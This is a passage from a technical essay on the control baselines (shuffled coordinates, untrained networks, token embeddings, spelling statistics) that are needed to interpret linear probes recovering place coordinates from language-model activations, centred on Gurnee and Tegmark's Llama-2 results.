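# Control baselines for latitude and longitude probes on language model activations

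## How coordinates are read from a language model, and why the result needs a comparison

A coordinate probe is a regression that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the vector of numbers a language model computes while processing the place's name. Given the vector for "Caspian Sea", a good probe returns roughly 42 degrees north and 51 degrees east. Because the language model was trained only to predict what comes next in text, the success of such probes has become standard evidence in the debate over whether language models contain something like a map of the world. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the same regression performs on inputs far simpler than a trained language model's activations.

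Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most place names take several tokens. Of the names tested in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), 97 per cent take more than one token in the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of openly released research models, with a median of three. For each token, the model looks up a fixed vector, the token embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "Sea" can come to depend on the "Caspian" before it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. In the Llama-2 models discussed below, an activation is a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Layer 0 is the token embedding, before attention or any other processing.

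A static word vector is one fixed list of numbers for a word, computed once from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Static word vectors are an older method and take much less computation.

### From a name to a pair of coordinates

The dispute centres on a result from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They used Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a list of 39,585 places from around the world.

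Gurnee and Tegmark built the list by querying DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, for populated places, natural features and structures. They kept the entries whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough proxy for whether a language model would know the place. Typical entries are "Los Angeles", "St. Peter's Basilica" and "Canary Islands". The list leans towards the English-speaking world, and it includes more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. About a quarter of the names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a region. The region is still in the name, which matters for any baseline that uses all of a name's words.

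They then ran each name through the model, preceded only by the token that marks the start of a text, and saved the activation at the name's last token for every layer. The last token is the natural choice because a Llama-2 model processes text from left to right, so only that token's activation can reflect the whole name. They also tried longer prompts. The saved activations form a table *A* for each layer, with one row per place and one column per entry of the activation. A second table, *Y*, holds the true latitude and longitude of each place.

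The probe is a ridge regression, which finds the table of weights *W* that solves

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of weights for each coordinate could fit chance patterns in the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring each candidate value by how well the regression predicted each training place when fitted to all the others. The predictions are $\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$, so the predicted latitude of a place is just a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation.

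All the scores come from a held-out test set, a part of the list that the fitting never touches. About one place in five belongs to it. (Of the 33,500 places for which Barenholtz could compute one kind of static word vector, 6,690 fall in the test part of the released split.)

The probes reached an R² on these held-out places of 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.896 for the 13-billion one and 0.911 for the 70-billion one, using activations taken at 60 per cent of each model's depth. Accuracy climbed smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same procedure on places in the United States and in New York City and got lower scores. Later work has re-examined the world-level figures but does not dispute that they are correct. Barenholtz, who is sceptical of the interpretation, repeated the measurement on Llama-2-7B and got 0.87.

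### What an R² of 0.9 means in kilometres

R² is the share of the variance in the held-out coordinates that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

If four places are at latitudes 0, 20, 40 and 60, their mean is 30, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 900 + 100 + 100 + 900 = 2,000. If a probe predicts 10, 20, 30 and 60, two predictions are exact and two are off by 10 degrees, so the squared errors add up to 200 and R² is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.9. A probe that predicts 30 every time scores 0. A probe that reverses the order, predicting 60, 40, 20 and 0, has squared errors that add up to 8,000 and scores −3. For the world places, Gurnee and Tegmark's figure is the average of the R² values for latitude and longitude.

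R² compares a probe's squared error with the variance of the true coordinates. That variance is large when the places are spread across the inhabited world, so a high R² still allows large errors. An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical (root mean square) error of about 32 per cent of the standard deviation. If the longitudes on a list have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error is 22 degrees, or about 2,450 kilometres along the equator, which can put many places in the wrong country.

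R² also doesn't measure how the error is distributed. In the example with four latitudes, a total squared error of 200 could come from four errors of about 7 degrees each, or from three exact predictions and one error of about 14 degrees. R² is 0.9 in both cases, but the median error is about 7 degrees in the first and zero in the second.

Barenholtz compared activations from Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, with entity vectors, which are fixed vectors learned from Wikipedia for places already identified. On 5,984 held-out places, both reach an R² of 0.79, averaged over latitude and longitude, but the median error is 1,192 kilometres for Pythia and 2,448 kilometres for the entity vectors. The likely explanation is that Pythia's guesses are usually much closer, but a minority of very large errors lowers its R² to the same value. R² and median error therefore support different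 conclusions about whether Pythia is more accurate.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a miss of 500 kilometres is far more serious on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. They therefore also report a "proximity error", the fraction of all predictions that lie closer to the true location than the prediction made for that place. Random guessing scores 0.5. This measure can also disagree with R². R² improves from 0.881 for the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.911 for the largest, but the proximity error under the ordinary split, averaged country by country, is 0.071 for both. Part of the reason may be that this average counts a country with a handful of places as heavily as one with thousands. A comparison between a language model and a baseline should report more than one measure.

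### The comparisons in the original paper

In the 2023 text, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from their result that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the conference version (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), they still favored the second option but described it more cautiously, as "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world".

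They tested the finding in several ways, including by varying the prompt. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference, which suggests that the model computes this information whether or not it is asked to. Writing the names in capitals lowered accuracy somewhat. Putting ten random tokens before each name, which they describe as a baseline, lowered it more than they had expected. They also tried a nonlinear probe and probes on far fewer dimensions, withheld whole countries or whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, from the training data, and looked for single neurons that track location.

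These checks are sensible, but they all use activations from the same trained Llama-2 models. They vary the text around the name, the type of probe, the data split or the part of the network. Even the random-token "baseline" uses a trained model, with added tokens that make its task harder. It therefore tests how robust the activations are, but it cannot show how well a probe would predict coordinates without a trained model.

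The paper lacks three comparisons that could have shown this: an untrained network (the same architecture with random weights), layer 0 (Barenholtz notes that the probing starts at layer 1), and static word vectors for the 39,585 names.

Gurnee and Tegmark did not run word vectors on their new list, though they cite earlier studies that had recovered rough locations from word vectors and co-occurrence counts. They set that work aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They also attribute the modest findings of an earlier comparison between word vectors and small language models to the size of the models. That may be a good reason to expect more from Llama-2, but it doesn't show how word vectors would perform on the new list, which has different names and a training set many times larger. Ruder made much the same complaint in *Do LMs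 Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter response to the paper. He found it unsurprising that a large model should encode locations, given what much older word vectors already encoded, and argued that prior models should serve as baselines before anyone concludes that the new ones are more spatially aware.

The complaint is especially strong because Gurnee and Tegmark presented "superficial statistics" as one of two possibilities, so someone has to measure how accurately such statistics predict coordinates. Barenholtz argues that static word vectors are about as direct a stand-in for these statistics as possible, since they record which words occur together and involve no processing of the name beyond taking an average. These vectors could plausibly carry geographic information, since *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and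 colleagues, 2026) traces the linear decodability of city coordinates to regularities in word co-occurrence.

### What a control baseline removes

A probe's score on learned features should be compared with its score on random features, not with zero. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, reports that a probe can decode a significant amount of information even from random features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analysis of scans of a dead salmon found responses to photographs of people. The paper reports a similar result for language models, in which a probe on a BERT network (an early language model) with fully random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy.

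The remedy is a control baseline, which trains and scores the same probe on the same places but uses a source that lacks the property under test. Researchers can test whether training on text matters by using an untrained model with the same architecture, and whether context matters by using the learned token vectors without the layers that combine them. Different baselines remove different properties, so no single one can serve as the only control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about randomised weights, shuffled labels and partly trained networks.

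One control keeps the probe's inputs unchanged and scrambles its targets. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced tasks that only the probe itself can learn, because the labels have no connection with anything in the representation. For coordinates, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle them among the places.

| Baseline | What the probe or predictor works from | Explanation under test |
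|---|---|---|
| Shuffled coordinates | The model's activations, each paired with some other place's coordinates | The probe has enough free weights to fit anything |
| Untrained network | Activations from the same architecture with random weights | Architecture and spelling suffice, without learning from text |
| Token embedding (layer 0) | The fixed vector for the name's last token | A fragment of the name gives the location away |
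| Name statistics | Spelling, length and frequency of the name | Names simply look different in different regions |
| Name average | The mean of the static word vectors in the name | Word co-occurrence suffices, without word order or context |
| Entity vector | A fixed vector for the place, already identified, learned from Wikipedia | Co-occurrence suffices once it is settled which place the name means |
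| Country-mean oracle | The place's true country and nothing else | Accuracy consists mostly in getting the country right |

The table includes the entity vector because place names are ambiguous. Gurnee and Tegmark counted 31 counties called Washington while cleaning their list of American places, and averaging the word vectors in the name gives the same result for all of them. Comparing the name average with the entity vector shows how much it helps to know which place is meant. The country-mean oracle addresses a concern that Gurnee and Tegmark raised, that a probe could do well using only the country, by predicting the country's centre for every place in it.

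When a baseline scores as well as the language model, whatever the baseline lacks was not necessary for that score. The model may still have it, and may arrive at its activations in a different way. When a baseline scores lower, something it lacks contributes to the model's accuracy, but the gap alone does not identify what. Llama-2 differs from a set of static word vectors in its use of context, amount of training text, training objective, architecture and number of dimensions, and Barenholtz concedes that his comparison cannot separate these.

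The easiest difference to deal with is the number of dimensions, which gives a regression with 4,096 inputs an advantage over one with 300, whatever the inputs mean. When Barenholtz cut the Llama-2-7B activations down to their 300 main directions of variation, R² fell only from 0.88 on both coordinates to 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, so the extra dimensions explain little of the model's lead. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contaminated benchmarks, a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

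Two of the baselines also receive information that the language model does not. The entity vector already identifies the place, and the oracle is given the true country, so neither is a fair comparison. If one of them scores as well as the model, its information is sufficient for that level of accuracy, but the score doesn't show whether a system starting from only the name could obtain that information as easily.

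The relevant measure is therefore excess accuracy, which is the probe's score on activations minus a stated baseline's score on the same places. The requirement to use the same places is easy to neglect, because some names have no static vector, and those names tend to be obscure. Barenholtz found that probing Llama-2-7B gives an R² of 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on places that have an entity vector, but only 0.70 and 0.71 on places that have none. A baseline scored only on the first group would look too strong when compared with a model scored on all places.

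## Shuffled coordinates and untrained networks

The shuffled-coordinate and untrained-network controls are easy to confuse because both involve randomness. Shuffling the coordinates breaks their connection with the activations, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The untrained-network control keeps the true coordinates, but the probe can use only what the architecture and the tokens of the name provide. A probe that fails completely on shuffled coordinates, as it should, may still do well on an untrained network.

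### Memorisation by the probe

Hewitt and Liang developed their control tasks for grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word in a sentence, with 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew one random tag for every distinct word and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. No amount of text could have taught ELMo these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and recalling the tag it had in the training data. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

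$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was far better at memorising random tags, so its score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo.

This control works because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang note that this overlap sets the upper limit on the control score. A list of places has no such overlap if each place appears only once. With shuffled coordinates, a probe can memorise Lisbon's false location during training, but this doesn't help it predict the unrelated false location of a held-out place such as Porto.

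In standard regression theory, a linear regression without a penalty, fitted with *p* inputs and *n* training places, explains about *p/n* of the variance in shuffled training coordinates. Its R² on held-out places is about −*p*/(*n* − *p*). Barenholtz's comparison has about 26,800 training places and a Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 entries, so these scores are roughly 0.15 and −0.18. A well-chosen ridge penalty would raise the held-out score to about zero. The published held-out score of 0.88 therefore cannot come from a probe that only memorizes individual places. Shuffling the coordinates mostly confirms what the held-out score already shows, though it would still catch errors such as test rows in the training data.

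Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, ran this control on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They measured errors in kilometres and averaged the control over ten random permutations of the coordinates. Selectivity is a difference between accuracies, so for a continuous target they used the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

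$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with true coordinates}}{\text{error with permuted coordinates}}$$

The linear probes missed by 3,077 to 4,498 kilometres on average with the true coordinates, depending on the model. Permuting the coordinates raised the average error to between about 6,900 and 7,100 kilometres for every model.

The ratio can mislead. Liétard and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the probe and report slightly larger error reductions for it, but its actual error on cities was larger than the linear probe's for all five of their language models. With GPT-2, the average error grew from 4,498 to 4,613 kilometres, and the error reduction rose from 0.36 to 0.42 only because the control error grew from 7,070 to 8,011 kilometres. The control error probably grew because a flexible probe fits the shuffled training data more closely and then makes more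 extreme predictions for held-out cities. Extra flexibility therefore worsens the control score and counts in the probe's favour, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's task it improves the control score and counts against the probe. It is safer to report the two errors separately.

A closer equivalent of the original control task would assign random locations based on a feature that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as the final token of each name. Every name ending in "County" might be assigned the same point in Mongolia, and every name ending in "Bridge" the same point in Chile. A probe could learn these labels and apply them to held-out names, and its score would measure how easily it can recognise a token and look up a location.

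Countries also recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a model's internal states at different positions in a chain of reasoning, and it uses two controls that would also work for places. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the true labels among the states at that position. Similarly, one could move each country as a block, so that everything in France received a location in Bolivia. A probe that only recognised countries would do about as well on this scrambled map as on the real one. One could also shuffle locations within each country, so that Lyon might receive Marseille's location but would stay in France. Gurnee and Tegmark report neither control.

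They did vary the probe's capacity directly, replacing the linear probe with a neural network with 256 hidden units. For Llama-2-7B, this increased the number of weights about 128-fold, from 8,192 to just over a million, but raised R² on the world places only from 0.881 to 0.897. The larger models gained similar amounts (0.896 to 0.916 and 0.911 to 0.926), and on places in New York City the bigger probe did slightly worse with all three models. If the accuracy came mainly from the probe's capacity, the bigger probe should have improved it more.

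Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the largest principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. This cut the number of weights by two to three orders of magnitude. As they added components back, the rank order of the predictions became accurate much sooner than R² did. They conclude that location accounts for a good deal of the variation in the activations, and that the probe needs its remaining weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. They found that the first several components grouped the places by type, which is why a few components were not enough.

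Barenholtz reduced the language model activations to 300 components, which gives the probe as many inputs as his static word vectors do. This barely lowered Llama-2-7B's scores, and Pythia-2.8B's fell only from 0.76 and 0.79 to 0.74 and 0.78. By the formula above, a regression on 300 inputs can absorb only about 1 per cent of the variance in shuffled training coordinates, so the probe's capacity is not a plausible explanation for these scores. But activations from an untrained network can also be 4,096 numbers long and can be reduced to 300 in the same way, so restricting the probe does not show what training contributed.

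### Why an untrained network need not score zero

A network with random weights computes an arbitrary but fixed function of the tokens. The weights are drawn once and then stay the same, so the network produces the same activation every time it processes the same name, and a probe on those activations won't necessarily fail.

In an untrained transformer of the Llama-2 kind, the tokeniser splits the name exactly as it would for the trained model. Each token has its own random vector, which is the same in every name. The attention layers pass the vectors of the earlier tokens through random matrices and add a mixture of the results to the last token's vector. Since the initial random weights are usually small, attention spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so some information about each of them reaches the last position. The resulting activation is roughly a sum of one contribution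 per token.

Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a linear probe can adjust one token's effect on its prediction with little change to the effects of the others. In effect, the probe learns a latitude and a longitude for each token and adds them up to make its prediction.

Suppose the training names include equal numbers of counties in Iowa, near 93 degrees west, and Ohio, near 83 degrees west, all written in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The probe can assign 88 degrees west to "County", a shift of 5 degrees west to "Iowa" and a shift of 5 degrees east to "Ohio". It then predicts 93 degrees west for the held-out name "Iowa's Adair County". The county is near 94.5 degrees west, so the predicted longitude is off by only about 120 kilometres, even though the network was never trained on text.

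Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote a quarter of the names in the world data in this form, roughly 10,000 places. A probe at layer 0 cannot use the region, because the last token no longer contains it. A probe on an untrained network still can, because the attention layers carry the region's token forward with everything else. Counties of the same state can also fall on both sides of the train-test split. If the variance in location were spread evenly over the list, a probe that predicted this quarter exactly and the mean for all other places would have an R² of about 0.25.

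The table fails when a token belongs to more than one location. If "Dallas" occurs in training mainly in names from Texas, its entry pulls the prediction for Dallas County, Iowa, several degrees too far south. An untrained network isn't strictly additive, because its nonlinear layers also respond to combinations of tokens, but those responses are arbitrary and help little with a combination that never occurred in training. A trained model can do better if the text it learned from distinguished the two places.

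Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recalls that no representation carries more information about a target than its input does. A trained Llama-2 computes its activation from the name using fixed weights, so in this strict sense the activation contains no more information about the location than the name does. An untrained network's activations contain just as much, provided that it maps different names to different activations. Training can still change how the activations are arranged, so that a probe fitted to some names also works for names whose tokens the probe has never encountered.

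### Random weights throughout, or only above the embeddings

Researchers use "untrained network" to mean either a network whose weights are all random, including the token embeddings, or one with random layers on top of token embeddings from a trained model. The difference matters most for tokens missing from the probe's training names. If "Nebraska" occurs only in the test set and its embedding is random, that embedding has no systematic relation to the embedding of "Iowa", so the probe cannot use it to locate Nebraska. With trained embeddings, the two vectors are probably similar, so the probe may place Nebraska near Iowa. A high score with trained embeddings can therefore reflect a good deal of learning from text.

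Hewitt and Liang tested the hybrid version by running an untrained recurrent network over ELMo's trained word vectors and comparing it with ELMo's two trained layers. They probed for parts of speech and for dependency edges, which link each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. The scores below are percentages for their linear probe on parts of speech and the comparably simple bilinear probe on dependency edges.

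| Source of the vectors | Parts of speech | Random tags (control) | Selectivity | Dependency edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers over trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

The random layers come within a point of the trained ones on parts of speech but are about 5 and 10 points behind on dependency edges. This is probably because most words have a usual part of speech, while a word's grammatical links depend on the words around it. Place names probably include both kinds. "Iowa" indicates the rough location of any county that follows it, but neither "Los" nor "Angeles" alone shows that the city is in California.

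The control column shows a weakness in selectivity, which is that the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. The probe is the same in all three rows, but it memorises random tags much better from the random layers than from ELMo's second layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It was the least selective probe compared, although another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions whether random labels measure the probe alone.

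The random layers also have a selectivity of 20.6, which can't reflect anything they learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be true of the trained word vectors underneath the random layers.

Hewitt and Liang learn more by combining the two controls. The probe is only slightly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the random layers (96.6 against 96.3). But it is worse at identifying individual words from the second layer, so its accuracy there must depend more on something other than word identity. They also discuss Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples. The same test would be easy to run on places. With 1,000 training names instead of 30,000,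 the probe would have seen far fewer of the tokens in the held-out names.

### The missing result for coordinates

Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz reports results for an untrained network, and no one appears to have published a score for a coordinate probe on place names processed by an untrained language model.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) came closest to an untrained-network control in *Position*, a paper against inflated claims about artificial general intelligence. They took Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places, kept those in countries ranked in football's world top ten, and passed data about them through a small network with one hidden layer of random weights. A ridge regression on the hidden layer produced a recognisable but imperfect map, which they published without an R².

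However, the network's input was not the names. It included the coordinates themselves with noise added, along with many irrelevant random features. Each coordinate entered as

$$0.5 \times \text{coordinate} + 0.5 \times \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 5)$$

Doubling this gives the true coordinate plus an error with a standard deviation of at most 5 degrees. The input therefore already contained nearly all the information about location, and the random layer only had to preserve it. Altmeyer and colleagues defend the set-up as a simulation of Llama-2, whose training text very likely contained coordinates or close correlates of them. But when Llama-2 processes the name "Caspian Sea", its input doesn't include that text, and anything retained from it has to be in the trained weights. The experiment is a fair demonstration that random projections preserve information, but it doesn't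 show how well a probe could recover locations from an untrained transformer given only names.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) includes a "random control" that is closer to shuffled coordinates than to the missing test on an untrained network. The method trains no probe. It takes a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late, subtracts one embedding from the other to get an axis, and ranks everything else by its projection on that axis. The random control picks the texts at random and assigns them to the two ends arbitrarily, but the embeddings still come from a fully trained model.

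They also applied this control only to time, on a set of newspaper articles. For geography, they used two pairs of places to define each axis and report correlations of 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude on a list of well-known places, without a random control. In a further test of longitude, they included the country in the text, as in "Manhattan, United States", which reveals part of the answer.

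Extending their control to geography would take care, because swapping the two ends of an axis flips the sign of the correlation. Assigning the ends arbitrarily therefore gives an average correlation of zero, whether or not the embeddings contain any geographic information. The useful figure would be how often randomly chosen pairs of places produce a correlation as strong as 0.94 in either direction.

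Garg's paper offers a way to see how much the missing untrained score matters. He places a probe's score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Llama-2-7B's score of 0.88 can be expressed as a share of the distance from the untrained network's score to 1. That share would be 83 per cent if the untrained network scored 0.3, and 70 per cent if it scored 0.6. The untrained network would need to score close to 0.88 to make Llama-2's training irrelevant, which is hard to believe because so many places have names whose distinctive tokens occur nowhere else on the list. A fully random network also probably can't do better than trained embeddings of all the tokens in a name, since those embeddings identify the tokens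 too and place related words near each other.

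## What a place name reveals by itself: tokens, spelling and frequency

Barenholtz measured how well a coordinate probe does on a trained model's token embeddings, which gives a rough idea of what an untrained network could achieve. He fitted one probe to the embedding of each name's last token and another to the "input mean", the average of the embeddings of all the name's tokens. Neither input has passed through any of the model's layers. The scores below are R² for latitude and longitude on the same 6,690 held-out places.

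| Input to the probe | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the last token (layer 0) | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Mean of all token embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| Activation at the last token, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.79 |

A single fragment of the name explains about half of the variance in coordinates. Averaging in the other fragments adds only a few percentage points.

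### One token or all of them

Since 97 per cent of the names take several tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, the layer-0 probe's input nearly always represents only part of the name. Llama-2's vocabulary is smaller (32,000 entries against about 50,000), so its tokenizer probably splits at least as many names.

All names that end in the same token have the same embedding at layer 0, and the probe has to make the same prediction for all of them. Adair County and Dallas County get identical coordinates. The best the probe can do is to predict, for each last token, the mean location of the places whose names end in it. Apart from chance variation in the test set, this limits its score to

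$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance within the groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

where each group contains the places that share a last token.

The limit can be high even when the groups are crude. Suppose one name in ten ends in "County", and the places with those names have an average longitude of 90 degrees west with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. The other places average 30 degrees east with a standard deviation of 70. The weighted average of the variances within the two groups is 0.1 × 225 + 0.9 × 4,900 = 4,432.5. The difference of 120 degrees between the group means adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 14,400 = 1,296, for a total of 5,728.5. Knowing only whether a name ends in "County" gives an R² of 0.23 for longitude. A few dozen endings of this kind could plausibly account for much of the layer-0 score.

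Barenholtz also probed for the year in which historical figures died, and there the last token did much worse than the input mean, with an R² of 0.31 against 0.52 for Llama-2-7B and 0.34 against 0.52 for Pythia-2.8B. The last token is probably more useful for places than for people because English place names often end in a general word such as "County", "River" or "station", which is more common in some countries than in others. The last fragment of a surname is a weaker clue to the century.

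The input mean has its own limitation. A linear probe applied to an average of vectors gives the average of what it would give for each vector alone:

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} e_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} w \cdot e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token *t*, *m* is the number of tokens and *w* holds the probe's weights for one coordinate. As with an untrained network, each token contributes a fixed latitude and longitude, and the prediction is their average. In a three-token name, a clearly Polish fragment makes up only a third of the average, and two uninformative fragments can pull the prediction far from Poland. The average also ignores how tokens are ordered and combined, so "New" and "York" contribute the same numbers together as they do in separate names.

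Barenholtz concludes that assembling multi-token names doesn't explain why the language models do better than static word vectors, which score about as well as the token embeddings. This is right if assembling means averaging. But recognising "Los Angeles" as one particular city is also assembly, and it requires the layers that combine tokens. It could account for some of Llama-2-7B's gain of 0.35 for latitude and 0.28 for longitude over the mean of its own input token embeddings.

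The input mean also provides a hypothetical score for the missing untrained-network control. If an untrained network scored as high as Llama-2-7B's input mean, about 0.57 averaged over the two coordinates, the trained model would be about 72 per cent of the way from that score to a perfect one on Garg's measure.

This figure is only an estimate. It may be too high, because trained embeddings already contain statistics of the text and so can't replace an untrained network. It could also be too low, because a probe might separate individual tokens more easily with random embeddings than with trained ones.

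To measure how much training on text added to the embeddings, one could assign each token in the vocabulary a random vector of 4,096 numbers, average these vectors over each name, fit the same probe and compare its score with the input mean's. Barenholtz doesn't report this comparison, which wouldn't require running the network.

### Endings and letter patterns

Many place-name endings belong to particular regions. Names in "-shire" are typically English, names in "-grad" are Slavic, and names in "-ac" are common in south-western France. A spelling baseline measures how well such patterns predict location when the predictor has only the letters of the name and has never processed any other text.

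The clearest evidence that the patterns are strong comes from *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names* (Dalvean, 2023), which compares 18,799 English place names with names from ten other countries, counting Ancient Rome as one. Dalvean's classifiers used 263 features of each name. Most record which letter stands in each of the first four and last four positions, and the rest cover vowels, consonants, length and the variety of letters. For each country, he trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate its names from the English ones, and tested it on names held out from training.

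The average accuracy was 92 per cent. The groups differ greatly in size, so a classifier can score well by always choosing the larger one. The last column below gives a baseline for comparison, calculated from the number of names in each group.

| England compared with | Names in the other group | Accuracy | Always choosing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18,175 | 91% | 51% |
| Sweden | 20,794 | 94% | 53% |
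| Ireland | 9,928 | 90% | 65% |
| Germany | 8,699 | 92% | 68% |
| Scotland | 4,203 | 82% | 82% |
| Wales | 2,814 | 92% | 87% |
| Ancient Rome | 1,688 | 98% | 92% |

A classifier that sees only the letters of a place name separates English names from French or Swedish ones very well. On English and Scottish names, it is no more accurate than always answering "England". It did learn some of the difference, since it recognised 65 per cent of the Scottish names while mislabelling 14 per cent of the English ones as Scottish, but many Scottish names look English.

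Dalvean also made the task easier than a coordinate probe's. He dropped every name that occurs in more than one country or has more than one word, while Gurnee and Tegmark's list contains many names with several words. Apart from a few Roman sites, his names all come from Europe, where language is a good guide to location.

Spelling is a much worse guide to location in countries where European settlers named the places. Dalvean's classifiers picked out the letters of "-ton" as a sign of Englishness and ranked "Harlington" as the most English name, but Arlington, in Virginia, differs from it by only one letter. If half of the "-ton" names on a list are in England, near 1 degree west, and half are in the eastern United States, near 80 degrees west, a least-squares regression given only the ending will place them all near 40 degrees west, in the middle of the Atlantic. Spelling probably identifies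 a name's language more reliably than its continent.

Within a small area, spelling can be more precise. *Modeling Swiss Toponyms with NLP*, a personal blog post, describes a network trained on about 33,500 names of populated places in Switzerland. The network learns to predict each letter of a name from the preceding letters and the place's coordinates. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole name at a given location, and Bayes' theorem turns this around:

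$$\Pr(\text{location } i \mid \text{name}) = \frac{r(\text{name}, i)}{\sum_j r(\text{name}, j)}$$

Here $r(\text{name}, i)$ is the network's probability for the name at the centre of municipality *i*, and the sum runs over all 2,324 Swiss municipalities, each with equal prior probability. The estimated location of the invented name "Zwinglikon" is between Zürich, Schaffhausen and St. Gallen, where "-ikon" is common, while that of "Zwingligen" is nearer to Bern. "Marseille" is placed in the French-speaking Lower Valais. These results are plausible, but they are single examples, and the post gives no accuracy on held-out names. As the Marseille example shows, the network can estimate where a name would fit, but it cannot take into account that a famous city in another country already has the name.

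Adams and McKenzie (2018), in *Crowdsourcing the Character of a Place*, built a more general tool, a network that classifies text geographically. It takes bytes as input, the units in which computers store characters, so it accepts any script without modification. They tested it on place names from the GeoNames database, Wikipedia articles, travel blogs and Twitter posts, and found it competitive with methods based on whole words. However, it assigns texts to classes rather than predicting latitude and longitude.

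None of this work gives an R² that can be compared with Llama-2's 0.88. A suitable baseline would be easy to build. It would count every sequence of two to five characters in each name, marking where words begin and end, and fit a ridge regression to the counts using Gurnee and Tegmark's own split. Dalvean converted accented letters to plain ones, on the grounds that an umlaut would give a name away, but a control for language models should keep the accents because the model receives them too. Since the number of distinct character sequences will be very large, the regression should also be run on the counts reduced to 300 dimensions. Names that contain a state, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", need a separate score, because "Iowa" locates the place without any regional pattern in spelling.

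Comparing this baseline with the random token vectors would also be informative. Neither includes anything learned from text, but character counts can reflect an ending shared by two different tokens, whereas random vectors encode no relationship between tokens.

### How the list itself gives locations away

What a name reveals about a place's type or fame can help a probe predict coordinates if type and fame vary by region within the list. They almost certainly vary by region in the list that Gurnee and Tegmark compiled.

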